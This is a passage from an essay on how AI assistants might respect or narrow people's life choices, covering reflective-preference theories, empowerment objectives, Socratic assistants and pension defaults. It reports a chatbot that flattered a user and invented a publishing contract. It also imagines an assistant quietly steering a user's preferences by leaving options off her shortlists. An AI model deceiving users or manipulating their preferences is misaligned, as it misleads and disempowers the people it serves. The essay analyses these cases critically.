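Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake in a cafeteria if the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit if the fruit is. "SuperReasoner" is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But if no fact settles how much health matters to him compared with pleasure, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. They conclude that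 purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they see no reason to believe that people contain such an agent.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can say what matters most to Joe without assuming he has an inner agent. If Joe generally worries about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, health matters more to him than sweets. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Joe regrets the cake when he is looking at his waistline in a mirror. If he had been in the cafeteria without his money, he might have regretted missing the cake. Asking him which of these is his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

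*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by separating how well people reason from whether their preferences are consistent. If only consistency matters, a system could look for a consistent set of preferences close to what Lena says and does, without assuming that she already has one. This defense seems to claim too much for large choices, since one consistent set might put music first and another security, with both equally close to the evidence. Somebody would still have to choose between them, and McCord raises the same difficulty about who defines the ideal.

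### Comparing two whole lives

Even if a system could remove Lena's biases, her idealized self would still have to compare life on tour with life at the firm. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this comparison cannot work. He starts from the premise that descriptions don't fully convey what a life is like, so the idealized chooser has to live each one. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern says the remaining options are to live the lives one after another and remember them all, or to have amnesia between them.

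If a person tries out several lives to compare them, remembering the earlier ones changes what the later ones are like. Someone who remembers thirty years as an accountant can't find out what a first tour is like for a 24-year-old who has never left home. Forgetting each life before starting the next avoids this problem, but it leaves the person with several verdicts from different points of view, which they still have to combine.

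If Lena's idealized self tours first, she might get used to applause and then find the office dull. If she starts at the firm, she might get used to having her own flat and then find the van squalid. The ratings, from 0 to 10, are invented.

| Order in which she samples the lives | Rating of touring | Rating of the firm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touring, then the firm | 8 | 6 | Touring |
| The firm, then touring | 4 | 7 | The firm |

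Averaged over the two orders, the firm scores higher than touring, 6.5 to 6. If we count only each life's score when she samples it first, which is roughly the effect of amnesia, touring scores higher, 8 to 7. She makes no mistake about either life in any of these calculations, so the result depends on a rule that someone else picked.

The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. What people can appreciate depends on their character, and the traits that let someone love the chaos of touring may stop them from enjoying well-ordered accounts. A chooser who could appreciate every possible life might be so unlike Lena that Lena would have no reason to care what the chooser thought.

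David Enoch asks why a theory should appeal to what people would want on reflection instead of what they actually want. We make sure a watch's battery is charged because a working watch is more likely to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. But on these theories Lena's good does depend on her responses, so there is no separate fact that better responses could reflect more accurately. A theorist who believes that some lives are good for Lena regardless of what she wants can explain why she judges better when informed, but must give up the idea that her own standards determine what is good for her.

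These objections have replies. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument seems to require a judge who never errs, which no moral theory can supply. Stephen Campbell, in a thesis that Gwern summarizes, would compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not precise, as people do when they compare flavors of ice cream. One commenter on Gwern's outline suggests that if informed selves disagree about which of two lives to recommend, neither life is better. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* drops the single judge and evaluates a life by how people feel about it while leading it.

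The commenter's suggestion seems the best of these for Lena, and it also affects how much an AI would narrow the way people live. Suppose 10,000 people have the ratings in the table, and half of them happen to try music first. Left alone, 5,000 would stay in music and 5,000 in offices, all content with what they chose. An AI that averaged over the two orders would send all 10,000 to offices. That would serve everyone's reflective preferences under a defensible definition, but it would eliminate one of the two ways of life for a gain that exists only under that definition. If the AI instead treated the two lives as tied and told people so, they could choose either.

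### Choices that change the chooser

The order of sampling matters because living a life changes the person. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes such changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, an experience transforms people epistemically if it teaches them what that experience is like in a way nothing else could, and personally if it changes things like their core preferences and life goals. Falling in love for the first time can change a person in both ways.

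Lena can't fully know beforehand what a year on tour would be like, and she might come back wanting different things. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes Paul's own answer, which is that an authentic life partly involves discovering what it is like to live with one's choices, even those that bring hardship. Lena could therefore go on tour to find out who she would become. An assistant could ask her whether she wanted to find out, but it couldn't answer that question by forecasting her satisfaction.

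In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) suggest that when people would be glad whichever of two lives they led, a direct appeal to welfare might break the tie, although they recognize that the two lives may have no common scale. An AI would then have to rely again on a wellbeing measure, with the gaps that reflective preferences were supposed to fill.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) distinguishes opting from drifting as ways of entering a new life. A person opts when she knowingly makes a choice that will change her and that she can't easily undo, aware of the life she is giving up. She drifts when she makes a series of small decisions without noticing that they commit her. Lena would be opting if she turned down the firm knowing what she might lose, and drifting if she took a temporary job there, then a permanent one, then a mortgage. Either can lead to happiness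 or misery, so a later survey of satisfaction can't show which one happened.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. In one case, a security guard in Guangdong worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. A chatbot praised the poems for months, then invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him where to go to sign it. When nobody came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the chat and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. In the second case, a student chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, even though AI is also reducing the entry-level work the degree used to lead to.

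The guard's case is mostly ordinary deception, so we don't need a new concept to explain it. The student's case is a better illustration because nobody lied. Ji argues that a score or a ranked list can make an open question about what sort of person to become look like an ordinary forecast. Suppose an assistant told Lena there was an 82% chance she would want the firm on reflection. She might accept, and feel that she had chosen, without thinking about the life she was turning down.

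Ji wants systems to disclose what they can't predict and which values they assume, and wants institutions to help people return to paths that a recommendation led them away from. This would matter most to people with few other advisers and little money to recover from a mistake. But Ji gives no way to measure the illusion. A user who thought hard before agreeing with the assistant would make the same choice as one who didn't think at all, so a researcher would have to look at something besides the choice, such as whether the user could describe the rejected option.

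### Wants that fit narrow circumstances

Reflection also starts from people's existing wants, which their circumstances may have shaped. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when a process people don't notice or control stops them from wanting what they can't have, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. He contrasted this with deliberately learning to live within one's limits.

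If Lena had grown up in a town with no venues, among people who thought of music as a hobby, she might sincerely prefer accountancy. Telling her what touring musicians earn might not change her mind, because her preference doesn't depend on a false belief. A full-information theorist can answer that her idealized self would also know vividly what touring is like, which might revive the desire. Or the theorist could ask what she would want if she had grown up surrounded by bands. But that woman would have had a different childhood and different friends, so it isn't obvious that her preferences should count as Lena's.

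An AI could produce the same effect. Suppose an assistant leaves touring off Lena's shortlists for two years because it predicts she would be happier doing something else, and she gradually stops thinking about touring. If the assistant then infers her reflective preferences from what she currently cares about, it will conclude that she wants office work. Its shortlists would have narrowed what she wants, and it could then use her narrower wants to justify offering her fewer options.

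Elster suggested that adaptive preferences, unlike learned ones, tend to reverse when circumstances do. The assistant could put touring back on the list for a few months and see whether her interest returned. But it should not assume that every modest wish is adaptive, because someone who gave up on a music career after five bad years and now enjoys a quiet job may have learned from the experience.

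### Capping how far a system may shift preferences

Two recent proposals try to repair the reflective approach. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that any system people use for long will change what they want, and try to limit the change. They define the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and without it:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀ )

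Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at step t, π for the system's policy, π₀ for a baseline policy, E for the expected value, and d for some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if it meets both of these conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step t

B limits total influence up to the final step T, and δ limits the gap at any one step.

Suppose we score how much Lena cares about music from 0 to 1, and her score would stay at 0.60 without the assistant. The assistant lowers it by 0.02 a month until it reaches 0.50 in the fifth month, then holds it there. This stays within the cap of δ = 0.10. The assistant's total influence is 0.30 over the first five months and 0.70 over the next seven, which uses up the budget of B = 1. It would exceed the budget in the thirteenth month unless it had returned her score to 0.60 by then. A lasting change uses some of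 the budget every month, however small or welcome it is, so the right budget depends on how many months the designer counts.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences shift, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so the assistant could take Lena from 0.60 to 0.50 in the first month. Because the formula compares expected values, an assistant equally likely to raise or lower her score by 0.30 would also have a gap of zero. A designer could fix both problems by limiting the change between steps and comparing whole distributions.

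The baseline is harder to set. Kanwal and Tran say it might be minimal intervention in some settings and what a human tutor would do in education. They concede that a no-intervention baseline fails where people are already on a harmful path, as with addiction or discrimination. If people in Lena's town had taught her not to want music, the cap would preserve the effect of that teaching. As her friends and teachers came to rely on AI, it would also become harder to estimate what she would have wanted without it.

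A cap on how much each person changes also doesn't prevent everyone from moving the same way. In the earlier illustration, 30.9% of people were better suited to touring. Suppose the numbers in that illustration instead described how much people wanted to tour, and assistants lowered everyone's number by a tenth of a point. The share who preferred touring would fall to 27.4%, although no individual had changed much.

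The cap works best with another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions, that the person looking back from the final step not be too dissatisfied with what happened. That condition alone would be close to the final-preferences rule that Carroll and colleagues criticize, since a system could satisfy it by changing the person who looks back. The cap limits how much the system can change her. Kanwal and Tran present these conditions as a sketch and leave the values of B and δ open.

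### Asking about values instead of preferences

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that correcting preferences is the wrong approach. To correct, or "launder", a preference, someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and a list of preferences can't settle that. They would rather state openly what counts as a value and collect people's values directly. They call the resulting descriptions "thick models of value" because these record why people care about something as well as what they choose. The "full stack" includes the companies, markets and governments around an AI system, which they also want to align with people's values.

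Their main example is a method called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and, after reflection, talked about whether the girl would have a chance to consult mentors she trusted. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. An algorithm uses the resulting network of judgments to find the values the group considers wisest.

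In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is impressive for a question about abortion, but it measures whether people accepted the procedure, not whether a chatbot that used the results would help anyone live better. The interviewer may also have suggested some of the considerations to people. Edelman and colleagues themselves say that how to tell moral assistance from subtle manipulation is an open problem. Kanwal and Tran object that the larger program describes what a coherent system would look like without saying how to train one.

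Asking about values could still help Lena. She told her assistant that she wanted security, and an interview might show that her real fear is having to ask her parents for money. A year of savings would solve that just as well as a career in accountancy. But what people attend to can change with their situation, as it did for Joe between the cafeteria and the mirror, so Lena might describe different values after a rehearsal than after opening a bill. And if a developer used the winning values to advise everybody in a similar situation, the advice would become more uniform, even if the group had chosen those values fairly.

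### Who does the reflecting

How well reflective preferences limit the drift depends on whether people do the reflecting or a system simulates it. Infante and colleagues describe a medical proposal that includes both. In one case, a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about risky treatments contradict one another. The proposal is to estimate how much the patient overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, remove those effects mathematically, and act on what is left. When patients are awake, a doctor can review the inconsistent answers with them and let them reconsider.

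If the assistant simulates Lena's reflection even though she is awake, it may count goods that a life-satisfaction score misses, which deals with one cause of the drift. Simulation does little about the limited information and may make that problem worse, because the assistant now has to predict the wishes of a more reflective Lena who doesn't exist, and nobody can check the prediction against her. If it falls back on what people like her usually want, it will again underestimate how many of them are exceptional. Simulation also gives her no practice at deciding, and as it improves, her position becomes more like that of someone wearing Alexander's earring.

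When Lena thinks a decision through herself, she gets practice and produces information that wasn't in anyone's data. She thought of asking the firm to hold the job for a year only after talking to two touring musicians. Other people in her position would talk to different musicians and reach different conclusions, so their lives would probably vary more than if one program had done the thinking for all of them. But thinking for oneself takes time, and few people would spend an evening on every insurance policy. It may also leave adaptive preferences intact.

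Simulation seems acceptable where every reasonable way of idealizing a person gives the same answer. Hardly anyone would refuse a tax credit or choose to pay more for the same electricity after an hour's thought. Where the answers differ, as they do for Lena's career, the assistant could offer its prediction for her to argue with. It would still influence her by choosing which considerations to raise and perhaps which musicians she talked to.

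## Protecting the power to choose

Each proposal so far requires an AI to work out what is good for Lena, what she wants, or what she would want. Other researchers propose that the AI protect her ability to choose and leave the choice to her. Some treat protecting that ability as a limit on what the AI may do, while others make increasing it the AI's goal.

### Opportunity without consistent preferences

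Before Sugden argued that Joe in the cafeteria may have no true ranking of cake and fruit, he had proposed a standard that doesn't need one in *The opportunity criterion* (2004). Under this standard, as he explains in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, an arrangement serves a person's interests if it lets her satisfy whatever preferences she wants to act on each time she has to choose. Joe is well served if he can reach both the cake and the fruit and afford either.

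Sugden takes "consumer sovereignty" literally. A sovereign gives orders that her subjects obey, rather than reporting her preferences to an observer who decides how much weight to give them. His 2004 paper models an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who don't choose rationally, and shows that this economy meets the criterion in equilibrium.

The view depends on how people regard their future selves. Sugden's "responsible agent" accepts her future wants as her own, even if she can't predict them and wouldn't approve of them today. By this standard, the assistant in Carroll and colleagues' case of Alice should order the fast food despite her earlier instruction.

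The economist Christian Schubert objects that people often want to restrict their own future choices, and that the criterion gives those wishes no value. Sugden replies that in a market people can buy devices for restraining themselves, but can also buy ways around them. Policymakers have to decide whether to enforce a person's earlier wish against the later one. Sugden admits that some people would choose enforcement, for example against addictive products, but thinks such cases are exceptional. They may be fairly common with phones, since most participants in Allcott's experiment set limits on their own use and kept them.

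Schubert would rather judge institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. Sugden replies that most people doing their weekly shopping would choose a well-stocked supermarket over a shop that sells only strange products they have never tasted, because they care more about getting what they want than about discovering new tastes. That is convincing for groceries, but Lena is choosing between two lives she has never tried, and she may mostly need to find out what she likes.

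The criterion protects people against losing options but does much less to prevent the other kinds of narrowing. An assistant that slowly interested Lena in office work would leave every tour open to her, and a responsible agent would accept the new wants as her own. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique based on a psychological theory of motivation, calls the criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient.

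### Life plans and minimum capabilities

The capability approach, which Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, judges people's situations by what they are able to do and be. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn it into a model of when an AI system really assists someone. They call the things a person does and is "functionings", and write them as

b = f(x; s, c)

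Here x stands for the person's resources (including information), s for the society she lives in, c for her characteristics (such as health and skills), and f for the way she uses what she has. Her freedom is the set of all combinations of functionings she could reach.

London and Heidari set two conditions that any acceptable interaction with a person must meet. First, it must leave her at least one way of living above a basic minimum in areas such as bodily health, practical reason and relationships. Second, it must not take away any of her best available life plans unless it leaves her a plan at least as good by her own values. A plan is among the best if no other available plan is at least as good in every respect she cares about and better in at least one.

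Suppose Lena cares about music and security, and would score three plans as follows:

| Plan | Music | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Touring | 9 | 3 |
| The firm | 2 | 9 |
| A temporary office job | 2 | 5 |

The firm is as good as the temporary job for music and better for security, so the assistant could drop the temporary job from her list, but not the firm or touring. A system that added up each row would rank touring above the firm, 12 to 11, and might stop mentioning the firm, which would break the second condition. If the assistant persuaded the firm to hold her place for a year, touring might score 6 for security instead of 3. The assistant would then have given her what London and Heidari call a meaningful benefit.

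They allow paternalism in rare cases. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them absent-mindedly boards the downtown train although he wants to go uptown. The other drags him off. That is justified because the second friend knows where the first wants to go, the first is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the means are proportionate. Stopping the whole train would be disproportionate. An AI assistant would rarely lack the time to tell someone, because it can nearly always send a message. If it thinks Lena has misread the tour contract, it can tell her so.

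The model also lets people choose to live below the minimum in some respect. Someone who could take time off but finds fulfillment in working very long hours should be free to do so. London and Heidari treat this case quite differently from that of a worker who has no alternative. They still think society may reasonably forbid some very dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if the bans meet the tests for justified paternalism.

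This goes further than Sugden's criterion because the person's characteristics include her skills. An assistant that let Lena's judgment weaken would change c and could leave her worse off, even if every job were still open to her. But the model covers the length of an interaction, not a whole life, so it would be hard to use to detect a loss that took ten years. London and Heidari also hold people's values fixed and define them as well-informed and considered. An assistant that applied the second condition would therefore need to know Lena's reflective preferences, which are hard to determine.

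### Empowerment as an objective

Another approach is to reward the AI for how much a person can affect the future, without asking what she wants to do with it. In AI research, "empowerment" has a technical meaning that dates from 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, takes the idea from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a channel is the most information it can reliably carry. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to what happens afterwards:

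empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later state of the world, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that if each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results a person can bring about.

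Lena's empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit if she can reach two distinct futures, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits if she can reach eight. An assistant that told her about six realistic careers she hadn't known she could enter would take her from two futures to eight, adding 2 bits. To add another 2 bits, it would need to take her from eight to thirty-two. If eight things might happen to her but she couldn't affect which, her empowerment would be 0 bits.

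The maximum is hard to compute, so researchers who train assistants often use "effective empowerment", the objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). It measures the mutual information for what the person actually tends to do, so a clear preference can lower it even when the person has lost no options. If Lena chose uniformly at random among eight futures, each certain to follow if chosen, her effective empowerment would be 3 bits. If she chose one of them 93% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it would be about 0.56 bits.

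#### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These often write a long block that starts well and then commits the programmer to something unintended. Ellis and colleagues took existing programs, stopped at a random point in each, and had a language model estimate how predictable the following text was. They trained the assistant to supply the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, then stop. They reasoned that predictable code depends little on what the programmer wants, while the next unpredictable token is probably a decision.

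In a double-blind study, 18 people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy this assistant more in practice. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2%, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The study shows that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. All the tasks were competition-style problems, though, and the results don't show that the assistant lets people write a wider range of programs.

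Using this method for careers instead of code would be risky, because the most predictable step in a life can also be the most important. In the version tested, a continuation counted as predictable if the model gave it more than about a 6% chance. If 70% of people like Lena chose the office, as in the earlier example, an assistant trained this way would treat her acceptance letter as predictable and write it for her.

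#### Counting goals instead of outcomes

A person can have many bits of influence that are worth nothing to her. A lamp with 1,024 colors gives its owner 10 bits, while a choice of eight careers gives 3. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer to give a person broad influence over things that matter to none of her goals, even when the alternative would let her achieve every one of them.

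Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals someone could attain. For each goal on a long list, the AI estimates C, the person's chance of reaching it if she tried, reduced if it would take a long time. Her power is

power = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + … )

The AI doesn't guess which goal she has. Eight goals she could certainly reach give 3 bits, as before, and two give 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham then combine people's scores, giving extra weight to those with the least power. They argue that an AI with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. So far they have worked this out for simplified situations and have not tested it on people.

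Squaring the chances reflects a preference for reliable options, which can count against unusual lives. Eight goals that Lena has an even chance of reaching are worth 8 × 0.25 = 2, the same as two certain ones (1 bit, after taking the base-2 logarithm). Seven are worth only 1.75, so an AI that maximized this number would trade seven such risky careers for two safe ones.

Someone also has to write the list of options. If it contains "music" and "office work", Lena loses half her options, or 1 bit, when she loses music. If it divides office work into eight specialisms and has one entry for music, she loses only 0.17 bits. Neither list is wrong, but an AI using the second would be much more likely to let music go. Any count of options depends on a judgment about which differences matter, so developers can't avoid value judgments by counting options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that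 either measure is a safe objective by itself, and say they are studying how an AI could game the choice of goals.

An assistant rewarded only for keeping Lena's options open would score best if she never signed anything, but options are useful partly because people eventually take one. Expanding one person's options can also reduce another's. If Lena's assistant booked every rehearsal room in town in case she wanted one, other bands would have nowhere to play. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way and was trained to increase the user's empowerment. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the setup, the bystander ended up with less influence than under a comparison assistant.

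### Stable rules

In 2009, five years after he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky suggested a different kind of limit in the essay *Free to Optimize*. He worried that help from something much more intelligent than people might be so strong that outcomes no longer depended on their own choices, or so reliable that they stopped making an effort.

His example is an AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned 99.975% of the money yourself, but you would have ended up with a million whatever you did. If you had been going to earn nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. If the AI instead gives everyone $1,000,000 and you earn $999,750 on top, it has helped you far more, yet every dollar you earn adds to what you end up with.

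An assistant that kept Lena's life satisfaction at 7 would be like the first AI. It would find her a better flat if the tour went badly and stop looking if the tour went well. She would make all her own decisions, but none would affect how satisfied she was, and counting her options would not reveal this problem.

Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI might improve the rules people live under and otherwise leave them alone. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to plan around. If the AI adjusted itself to each person, people would plead with it for exceptions, which nobody does with gravity. He compares this stability to the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, so that people know where they stand even if a judge could have decided a particular case slightly better. He adds that modern law fails this test, since nobody can know all of it. For Lena,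 one of the AI's rules might be that anyone who leaves a profession before thirty can return at the same level.

An AI that chose the rules would still steer people. A right to return to a profession would encourage touring by making it safer, while a rule that paid people to stay in one job would discourage it. But each person could work out what the rules meant for them and use them for purposes the AI had never considered. One commenter doubted that any worthwhile rules would be simple enough to understand. Yudkowsky offered the idea only as a minimum that any better solution should match. The AI would also have to let people make terrible mistakes within the rules.

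### Questions in place of nudges

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, starts from a dilemma. Modern life requires more and harder decisions than people can handle alone. If they refuse help from AI, they will become ineffective and lose their agency, especially when they compete with others who accept it. If they accept it, they risk what he calls "autocomplete for life", in which their priorities come less and less from themselves and they lose their autonomy. For Koralus, autonomy means owning one's judgments about what is true and what to do.

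He first disputes Sunstein's claim that nudges are inevitable. Every choice has some setting, but not all settings are designed. Many old cities grew without a plan, and calling them examples of urban planning would stretch the term. He adds that framing effects are hard to find, and that people often choose the same thing however the question is worded. He also argues that a government can't treat what it does and what it allows as equivalent, because a liberal government has to leave many things alone.

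His main argument is about how societies learn. Market prices come from millions of separate decisions, and science advances through researchers who mostly set their own agendas and criticize one another. Markets and science can therefore correct their own mistakes, and Koralus thinks this ability is worth more in the long run than any particular price or theory they have produced. So he judges a default partly by how it affects people's ability to adapt. For much of the twentieth century, many employers provided a pension based on final salary, and workers didn't need to plan for retirement. When the system changed, the habit of not planning became harmful. Automatic enrollment now helps people who never learned to plan, but it may also leave them unprepared for the next change.

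Koralus thinks AI would make this worse. An adviser has to rely on some model of how the world works. If everyone uses the same model to judge their options, fewer people will try what it rules out and discover that it was wrong. People also work out what they value partly by making decisions, so an adviser involved in all of them could shape the standards they later use to judge its advice. And if many people's advisers use the same criteria, companies will learn to exploit those criteria, as some already do to make their clients appear in chatbots' answers.

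Personalization, Sunstein's remedy for clumsy nudges, creates an accountability problem. Everybody can see a warning on a soda bottle and argue about it. If an AI shows the warning to Lena but not to her bandmate, they have no shared experience to object to. Koralus also asks who would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they disliked. He concludes that personalized versions of many existing nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the AI.

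#### How a Socratic assistant would work

Koralus's alternative comes from philosophy teaching. Suppose you believe that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone then asks you to imagine reading the time at noon from a watch that, unknown to you, has stopped at twelve. Do you know that it is noon? Most people decide that they don't, and give up their definition. Although someone else raised the question, the new view is their own because they reached it by their own standards.

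He describes the goal as "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" means relating to questions). A judgment is in equilibrium if you would keep it whichever of a suitable range of questions you considered, though you don't have to consider them all. If you have stocked your fridge carefully, you can eat whatever you find there, since you would probably keep your choice if you considered health and cost. But suppose a delivery app shows a large sign for today's most popular restaurant, and you rush to order from it because you are afraid of missing out. You would probably not defend that reason if asked.

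The assistant would keep sets of important questions for each subject, which Koralus calls inquiry complexes. These would come from communities the user had chosen to join, and would change as those communities learned. Like a good philosophy tutor, the assistant would make sure the user had faced the main questions, and wouldn't mind if the user reached a different conclusion from its own. Lena's assistant might ask what she would do if the band broke up in its sixth month, and whether she would still want the job if her parents never heard about it. If touring still seemed right to her, it would help her plan the tour.

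Koralus also requires that users own the system and its settings. The system would have to be secure against tampering and private enough to protect freedom of thought. It could learn from its user and from other people's assistants with permission. Users could buy assistants and sets of questions from competing suppliers and replace parts as technology improved.

This approach leaves the thinking to the user, and it is the most detailed answer so far to the worry that people will stop using their judgment. But choosing the questions also influences the user. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own opinions affect which questions come up, and the stopped watch example leads most students to the same conclusion. If one popular set of career questions began with pensions, millions of people might think carefully and still choose similar lives. Competition between suppliers would help only if people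 used different ones. His objection to gruesome warnings also applies here, since someone who wants a quick answer may not buy an assistant that replies with a question.

### What a good assistant owes its user

A developer could also start from the AI's job. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI serving one person in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role. A general-purpose assistant should match the ideal of a good assistant instead of its user's preferences or human morality as a whole. They think developers partly do this already. When raters compare two answers for harmlessness, they apply a standard rather than report which answer they would enjoy.

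This avoids having to measure Lena's wellbeing or count her options. A good assistant doesn't sign contracts for a client without asking, whatever it predicts about her happiness. But people disagree about what it should do when a client is making a mistake, and the companies that build assistants have had to write down an answer.

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, but should also respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. The constitution describes paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on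 reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, in October 2026. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within limits OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of it.

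Both companies protect choice without making it absolute, and both leave some decisions to the model's judgment. To decide whether Lena would endorse relying on it for career advice, Claude has to estimate what she would want on reflection, though it could ask her. If she told an OpenAI model to choose for her and stop asking questions, obeying her might conflict with protecting her agency.

Assistants may also fail to follow their instructions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tested assistants on six behaviors that support human agency, using language models to simulate the users and grade the replies, and found low to moderate support. Anthropic's models did best overall but were worst at not manipulating users' values. The test is older than both documents, so it can't show whether they have helped.

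### The costs of protecting choice

An AI that protects people's choices has to decide what to do when they would rather not choose. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, points out that people often have good reasons to delegate. They may be busy, know they lack expertise, or not want to be responsible for a painful decision. If an institution makes them choose anyway because it thinks choosing is good for them, it is overriding their judgment. Mill's argument that individuals know their own interests best would also apply to the decision not to choose.

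So an assistant that answered every request with a Socratic question and refused to give an opinion would be paternalistic too. Sunstein prefers to ask people to choose but let them accept a default if they don't want to. He recognizes that deciding not to choose can be a mistake, for example if someone avoids an hour of reading and is worse off for thirty years. Lena could reasonably let her assistant pick her insurance every year. Delegating every decision would be harder to justify if Tocqueville was right about small decisions, but stopping her would still be paternalistic.

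Extra options can also make people worse off. In the best-known experiment, shoppers who could taste 24 jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers who could taste six. Sugden points out that later research did not replicate this result, and that Walmart and Amazon have succeeded by offering a huge range. He is probably right that the effect is weaker than its reputation. But an option can also harm people by changing what others expect. Suppose assistants let job applicants share their complete message history with employers. Nobody has to, but once most applicants do, an employer may wonder what the others are hiding, and Lena would have been better off if the option had never existed.

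Some people will use their freedom to choose badly. In the earlier illustration with weak information (r = 0.2), about 22% of the population would follow a hunch, go on tour and score lower than they would have at the firm, compared with about 5% under the optimizer. About 19% would go on tour and score higher, compared with 8% under the optimizer. Protecting choice in this example more than doubles the number of people who find an unusual life that suits them, but it also more than quadruples the number who try one and would have been better off at the firm. A rule that let people return to their old profession would make that mistake less harmful without anyone having to predict who would make it.

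## Whether guided choices become more alike

Critics of AI guidance expect it to make people's choices more alike, while Sunstein expects personalization to give different people different help. Researchers have tested parts of this dispute, but mostly in studies of pensions, shopping and text, not of how people live overall.

### What a pension default did

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from a large American company. Until April 1998, its employees had to sign up to join its 401(k), a retirement savings plan. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, when both groups had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one.

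The default was to contribute 3% of pay and put all of it in a money market fund, a cautious investment. Of the later group, 61% had exactly this combination, compared with only about 1% of earlier employees. Madrian and Shea think some people never got around to changing the default and others took it as the company's advice.

The default also made different kinds of employees behave more alike. In the earlier group, 43% of white employees and 22% of Black employees participated, compared with 88% and 81% in the later group. The gap between the pay bands with the highest and lowest participation shrank from about 55 percentage points to 15.

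But most of the earlier employees were already alike, since 63% of them saved nothing in the plan. In the later group, 65% contributed exactly 3%. Under both rules, nearly two-thirds of people got the outcome that required no action, so the new default mostly changed that shared outcome from saving nothing to contributing 3%. It did reduce variety among people who would have saved anyway. Madrian and Shea's figures suggest that about 12% of the later group contributed 3% when they would otherwise have picked another rate. That is about a third of those who would have joined without the default.

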